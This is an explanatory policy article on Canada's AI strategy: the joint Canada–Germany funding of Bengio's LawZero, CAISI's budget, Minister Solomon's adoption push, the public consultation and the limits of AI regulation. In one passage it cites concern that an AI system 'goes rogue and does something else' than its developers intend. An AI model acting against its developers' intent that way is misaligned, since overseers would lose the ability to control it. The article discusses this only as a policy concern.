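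The September commitment, which LawZero (2026) described as "up to" $300 million, was about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. There is no public information on each government's share, the conditions, or whether LawZero has received any of the money. If Canada is paying half, its share would be up to $150 million, three times what AI for All gives CAISI, the federal government's own safety institute.

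LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data centre companies. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, described the infrastructure as dedicated sovereign computing in Canada. But only part of the new infrastructure will be in Canada, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*, and the location of the rest is not public.

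Even the full $300 million would be far less than the billions that the leading AI companies spend on computing. Spread over five years, it would come to $60 million a year. If 200 employees cost $200,000 each a year, LawZero would have $20 million a year left for computing and everything else. That might be enough to show that a smaller Scientist AI works, but it is unlikely to pay for one that matches the best commercial models.

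### Sovereignty, safety and leverage

In September, Solomon said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that the next generation of AI is safe and built "on Canadian terms". He had put more weight on safety in New Delhi, where he said safety research "cannot be an afterthought", but he also said there that Canada needed its own infrastructure for it.

In the Munich declaration, Canada and Germany likewise said they want to expand secure computing, commercialize research and depend less on foreign technology. Both ministers see LawZero as partly an industrial project. The two countries announced its funding on the same day that Cohere announced its merger with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. At the conference, Wildberger said "billions of people" would want safe and open models.

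Sovereignty is also the easier reason for a minister to defend, because Canada will still have some of the researchers and computers if Scientist AI fails. The safety argument is sound only if the design works, or at least if the attempt teaches other developers something useful.

Bengio combines the two arguments. He told the conference that he wanted LawZero's technology to be safe and to "leapfrog the frontier models" from other countries. He said that would put "cards in the deck of middle powers like Canada and Germany". A safe system that lagged far behind American and Chinese models would give middle powers much less leverage, so this argument depends on the untested claim that Scientist AI can compete.

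It is also in some tension with his call to ban superintelligence. Bengio can consistently support both if the system he wants to build only makes predictions. But he and his co-authors say their guarantees would not stop anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. A government that had paid for it to gain leverage would have a reason to do so.

### Is LawZero independent?

LawZero says it is a non-profit so that it can be "insulated from market and government pressures". Non-profit status protects it from shareholders who want a quick return, but a funder could still stop paying. If LawZero received the full $300 million and raised nothing else after August 2025, governments would have supplied more than four-fifths of its money.

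The board offers some protection. Its chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of them represents Canada or Germany. Having two government funders may also help, since one could continue if the other withdrew, but they agreed on this project together and want much the same things from it.

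Bengio is also connected to Ottawa through Mila, where he is still a researcher. Mila was negotiating its own federal funding in September. None of this shows that anyone has put pressure on LawZero. But Bengio signed the call to ban superintelligence before the governments made their commitment, so his signature is little evidence of how freely he will criticize them now.

The funding agreements would be better evidence. They should specify whether LawZero can publish results that embarrass a funder, who owns the technology, and on what grounds a government can withhold a payment. Bengio told Goldman that the board should help keep Scientist AI from becoming "a tool of domination". If Ottawa or Berlin wanted to use the system for military or intelligence work, the board might have to refuse LawZero's largest funders.

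## Does the push for AI adoption conflict with safety research?

Ottawa spends more on AI safety research than it did before Solomon took office, so his push for adoption has not taken money from that research. But adoption gets far more money, and Canada still has no law requiring companies to test their most powerful models. Many of his critics, including one who holds a federal research chair, object mainly to the lack of such a law.

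### From "over-indexing" to "goes rogue"

In his first speech as minister, on 10 June 2025, Solomon said Ottawa would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". It would buy Canadian AI for its own use and encourage businesses to adopt the technology, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*. He was in no hurry to replace an AI bill that had died in January, because the United States and China had "no desire to buy into any constraint or regulation". New rules would deal with privacy and data protection.

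A month later, at the offices of Scale AI, a federally funded industry cluster, he said Canada was in a "crisis moment". He said countries that mastered AI would dominate and the others would be "part of the road" under the bulldozer, according to BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon unveils fresh AI project funding*.

Solomon's tone had changed by February 2026. Global News reported that, when asked whether he still worried about over-indexing on regulation, he said he wanted a balance between "keeping Canadians safe" and rules that "allow for innovation". That month he also told his New Delhi audience that safety research "cannot be an afterthought".

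Solomon argued for adoption as strongly as before in *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*, a July 2026 interview with BetaKit. He compared AI to rural broadband, the CBC and school pencils, which governments paid for so that everyone would have them. Asked whether he considered AI as basic as reading and writing, he said yes.

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying people in the industry feared that AI could "kill us all". Solomon acknowledged "real concerns" but said such warnings weren't new, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). He pointed to his government's privacy legislation, which has little to do with that fear.

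Solomon answered more directly on 10 November, when a reporter asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI. He brought up the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system do what its developers intend. He called it a "real concern" that a system "goes rogue and does something else", as Jäger (2026) reported in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*. His solution was to "build better AI", and he gave Bengio's work as an example. So he now accepts the danger Bengio describes, but he still does not treat it as a reason to slow down.

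Solomon has also cited Bengio's reputation as proof of Canada's standing. Early in 2026, a Liberal MP asked him how Canada would attract researchers. Solomon replied that Hinton, Bengio and Sutton headed the three institutes, listed their Nobel and Turing prizes, and said the institutes were "churning out the best and the brightest", according to openparliament.ca. He didn't mention that Hinton and Bengio had called for a ban on superintelligence a few months earlier, though he had no particular need to in an answer about recruitment. In November he cited both Bengio's fame and his fears, calling him the world's most cited scientist and "really worried about this very issue". He also repeated the mistake that Bengio runs Mila.

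### What the Canadian AI Safety Institute can do

The federal government set up CAISI in November 2024, before Solomon entered politics, with $50 million over five years from that year's budget. CIFAR runs one half of its research, in which scientists propose their own projects. The National Research Council runs the other half, on questions the government chooses.

In July 2025 CAISI contributed $1 million, through CIFAR, to the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads. This was about 3% of the project's $29 million. Government of Canada (2025) lists Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the other backers and Bengio among the advisers. Researchers can apply for grants of up to $1.8 million and for computing time, and private funders offer venture capital to those with a commercial idea.

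The $50 million for CAISI in AI for All is additional money, not a renewal of its founding budget, which was also $50 million. In the strategy, the Government of Canada promises to "expand" what CAISI does, and Solomon called the money "another $50 million" in November. The strategy does not give the number of years the money covers, so CAISI's annual budget may or may not double.

CAISI can fund research, track risks and test models. No Canadian law lets it order a company to hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release, so it relies on companies to cooperate. Cohere agreed in 2025 to work with CAISI on research, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, a model it considered too powerful for general release, and the Canadian government had access by June 2026, as Rieger (2026) noted in *Is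 Canada’s AI strategy a plan of action?*.

### Two per cent of the strategy

FIPA, a privacy association in British Columbia, says a government spokesperson also used the $2.3 billion total reported in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (2026). The new sums in the strategy add up to slightly more.

| New money in AI for All | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for smaller companies | $700 million | 30% |
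| Regional programmes for adoption and commercialization | $500 million | 21% |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | 21% |
| Projects to improve health care | $200 million | 8% |
| Commercialization at the three institutes | $130 million | 6% |
| Health Sector Data Space | $100 million | 4% |
| VITAL, a hospital data platform | $100 million | 4% |
| CAISI | $50 million | 2% |
| AI tools for artists and other creators | $50 million | 2% |
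| Digital skills for schoolchildren | $30 million | 1% |
| Total | $2.36 billion | |

iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reaches $2.86 billion by adding a $500 million programme from the Business Development Bank of Canada to help small firms finance AI. On that count CAISI's share falls to 1.7%.

Neither total includes LawZero's funding. The strategy praises LawZero but gives no sum for it, and the funding announcement came three months later. On 23 September, Solomon said Canada was investing $150 million, half of the $300 million promised jointly with Germany, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Jäger gives $150 million as the two countries' combined amount, which does not match LawZero's own figure. Adding Canada's $150 million brings safety funding to $200 million out of $2.51 billion,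 or 8%.

Government funding for companies has also grown since June. In November, the Conservatives challenged Ottawa to justify a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, according to The Logic. The investment is more than ten times Canada's contribution to LawZero, though the government may recover some of the money if Cohere does well.

These shares are only a rough guide to priorities. Processors cost more than researchers, so a government that valued both equally would still spend more on computing. The count also leaves out safety work by chairholders such as AJung Moon at McGill, whose chair falls under a different budget.

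### Does adoption crowd out safety?

Avi Lewis, leader of the New Democratic Party, accused the government of "rushing ahead, with no brakes" when the strategy came out. According to Global News, the Conservatives said the promised safety and security was "nowhere to be found" in it. Wendy Wong, a University of British Columbia professor who studies AI and human rights, had made a similar complaint that spring about the government's report on its public consultation, saying it put economic benefits first and made security and public engagement seem like "secondary thoughts".

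The strategy's targets are stronger evidence of a conflict than its budget is. Ottawa wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. It has no comparable target for safety, such as a number of models that CAISI should test each year. Officials usually put more effort into meeting a numerical target than into keeping a general promise.

But safety research has gained so far, which suggests that adoption is not crowding it out. Lewis was mostly asking for regulations, rather than research, to protect workers, young people, privacy, and water and energy supplies.

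Solomon said in his defence in November that much of the AI Canadians use is already tested and regulated. For example, a company can't release an AI medical device without approval. Many of the tools his government promotes are very different from the AI that Bengio fears. One of them, CHARTWatch, monitors patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto and warns nurses hours before someone gets dangerously ill. A study found that unexpected deaths on the ward dropped by 26% after the hospital started using it. More hospitals could use software like this without making alignment research harder.

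The defence is weaker for AI agents. AI for All promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", but LawZero exists because Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to make advanced agents trustworthy. Today's agents for students may be harmless enough, but the government is promising them before CAISI has any power to decide which ones qualify as trusted.

### Does safety research make people trust AI?

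Solomon does not think he has to choose between promoting AI adoption and supporting safety research. His government argues in the strategy that "trust is not a brake on innovation", because people won't use technology they consider dangerous. In September 2025 he said the three institutes were among the best ways to build trust and could also help companies adopt AI, according to Amii's *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”* (2025). Mila's Valérie Pisano agrees, calling the choice between innovation and regulation "a fake polarity".

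Canadians distrust AI. The strategy cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and reports that half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity. In a 30-country Ipsos survey, Canadians were the least enthusiastic about products that use AI. 31% said such products excited them, and two-thirds said they were nervous.

Some of the hostility has turned physical. About ten people vandalized Mila's offices on 15 September, and police arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby, according to The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that their graffiti included the words "Burn the Data Centers". The actions of about ten people don't show what most Canadians think, or whether safety research would change their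 minds.

It is less clear that distrust keeps businesses from using AI. Statistics Canada found that 78% of firms not using AI did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The government cites this figure and concludes that companies need practical products that solve their problems. That is a good argument for the adoption programmes, but the figure also suggests that many firms would not use AI even if they thought it was perfectly safe.

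Alignment research may not do much for public trust, at least soon. The government lists deepfakes, misuse of personal data and lost jobs among the public's worries, and a better theory of how to control advanced AI would not fix any of them. Research should also sometimes reduce trust. If CAISI tested a popular model and found it dangerous, adoption of that model should fall. Solomon's two goals would then conflict, and he has not said which he would put first.

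### Thirty days of consultation

In June 2025 Solomon said he would not hold another large consultation, but that October he held one, a 30-day "national sprint" alongside a task force of 28 experts. It drew more than 11,000 submissions. The government's report described a deep split between members of the public, who worried about risks and wanted strong regulation, and industry and scientific respondents, who were more optimistic.

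The institutes also had access to the government outside the sprint. Amii's Cam Linke already sat on the government's AI advisory council and had interviewed Solomon on stage a few weeks before the sprint began. Pisano appeared on a panel with Solomon at the Liberal convention in the spring.

Ron Deibert, director of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, refused to take part. "I don't want to lend credibility to such flawed processes by participating," he said, according to Citizen Lab's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* (2026). He wanted much more transparency from AI companies and an update to Canada's privacy laws. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, later complained of a gap between what the government heard and what it reported.

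Solomon has defended the consultation as large and open. In early 2026, Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois MP, reminded him that he had promised to publish everything and asked whether anyone could now read the submissions online. Solomon said yes, but Mark Schaan, a senior official sitting with him, then explained that the department had posted the task force's reports and a summary of the rest. Because the government wrote that summary, it is of little use to someone who doubts that the government listened.

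Deibert did get part of what he wanted later, when Solomon introduced privacy legislation.

### Money for science, few rules for companies

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of the larger Bill C-27, died in January 2025. It would have set requirements for uses of AI that could significantly affect people. Solomon told BetaKit that he would not bring it back, though he might reuse parts of it. AI for All contains no plan for an AI-specific law.

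Ottawa has since introduced several bills on narrower subjects. Solomon said in November that his legislation would let people get their data deleted and AI deepfakes taken down, and stop surveillance pricing, in which a company uses someone's personal data to decide what to charge them. The government has also proposed rules for chatbots and a digital regulator that he said would "have teeth". Other measures are voluntary, including a code of conduct for developers of generative AI, a certification scheme for trustworthy products and principles for building data centres.

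Nothing Solomon has described in these bills would require companies to test advanced models before release. Geist thinks Ottawa was right not to copy the European Union's AI Act, which has been hard to put into practice. But in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (Geist, 2026), he argued for a transparency law requiring companies to disclose where they use AI and which works they trained it on. He also wrote that more money for CAISI cannot by itself deal with problems such as automated hiring or police use of AI.

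Blair Attard-Frost, a University of Alberta professor who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, called the government's framework "mostly voluntary and opaque". Attard-Frost thought ministers knew they had to regulate but were "nervous about scaring investment away", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*. Taylor Owen, a member of Solomon's task force, said stronger protections in the strategy itself would have shown Canadians that their safety was a core part of the plan. These criticisms date from June, before most of the new bills, but the bills do not address Attard-Frost's point about the rules for AI developers.

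A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed how little Ottawa could require of AI companies. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier for misuse connected to violence but had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company's executives to Ottawa, and OpenAI changed its internal procedures. By June the government had not changed its policy, so AI companies could still largely decide for themselves whether to call the police.

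Hinton and Bengio have concentrated on international rules. In October 2026, they joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. A month earlier, Bengio said governments might be near a turning point on regulation, according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026).

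Solomon has moved closest to safety researchers on international oversight. In 2025 he cited American and Chinese resistance to regulation as a reason not to regulate. In September 2026 the United States was still rejecting regulation, but Canada joined 19 other countries at the United Nations in asking for stronger oversight (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). That week Solomon also asked other G7 countries to help set up a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney has used stronger language, calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026).

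The proposed board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate their rules for banks. Its recommendations are not legally binding, so each country has to put them into its own law. A similar board for AI could agree that companies must test their models before release, but Canada would need a law to enforce that, and Solomon has not proposed one.
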